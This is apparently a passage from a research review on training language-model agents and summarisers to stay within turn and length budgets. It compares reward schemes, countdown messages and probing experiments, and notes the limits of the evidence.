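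The choice of budgets exaggerates part of this difference. For AppWorld, the researchers measured the spending of agents trained only on success and set the training budgets at six percentiles of it, from the 1st to the 90th. Such an agent would therefore stay within the smallest budget about 1% of the time, and within the median budget about half the time, if it ignored the budget entirely. It is more informative that its spending hardly changed with the stated budget.

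The successful agents also made more API calls per turn when they had fewer turns. With a budget of 10 turns, three of the 9B agents made about 1.9 calls per turn, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32 turns. The agent trained only on success made about one call per turn at every budget, although its prompt contained the same advice to combine calls. These averages cover only runs that finished within the budget, so they may overstate the difference between typical runs.

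Harsh penalties made agents cautious. Gate-Neg generally kept agents within the budget most often, but its rate of success within the budget was, on average, 6.0 percentage points below the best method's at each budget. The gap was 2.9 points for Dual and 3.3 for Gate. These differences are too small to rank the methods, since most results come from a single training run. When the researchers repeated the training for another reward, success rates differed by about 10 points between runs at some budgets.

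Stopping every training run at the limit did worse than Gate by an average of 7.6 points. With this cutoff, an agent can't go over the limit during training, so it never learns to avoid doing so.

The trained agents also did better at budgets they hadn't seen in training and on ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. However, every version of the training included a message showing the running balance. An agent with a turn budget could also count the turns in its conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how much it relies on the message. Showing a trained agent a false balance would help test this. If it had used 5 of 20 turns but the message showed only 3 left, an agent that relied on the message would start finishing the task.

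### Why counters help in some cases and not others

The countdown nearly eliminated misses in headlines and summaries, but a visible budget did little for untrained agents. This is partly because the summarising models had learned what the countdown meant during training. GPT-4.1 had no such training, but CAPEL's prompt specified exactly what to write after each number. The agents were given a number but no rule for turning it into a plan.

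A summary can usually end a few words early with little loss, but an agent that stops early may leave its task unfinished. To stay within a budget, the agent has to choose a shorter approach several turns in advance. A model can therefore read the remaining amount correctly and still exceed the budget because it can't predict how much the rest of the task will use.

### Probing models before and after training

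Measurements of output alone can't show whether length training improves a model's count or teaches it to use one it already had. Butcher and colleagues measured only output, as did Lamb and colleagues. Moon and colleagues also looked inside the models, using probes before and after fine-tuning on summaries. The probes could already read the step number accurately before this training, but changing the units that carried it affected length more reliably afterwards. This suggests that training can strengthen the link between an existing signal and the output. But the training used ordinary summaries and did not directly reward meeting a length target.

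The same comparison on a model such as *L1* would be more informative. Researchers could give both versions of the model identical texts, with the same targets in the prompt. They could then train new probes on each version, one for the elapsed length and one for the length still needed to reach the target. If only the second probe improved, training would probably have taught the model to compare its count with the target. If neither improved but the trained version hit its targets, training would more likely have changed how the model uses the information to stop.
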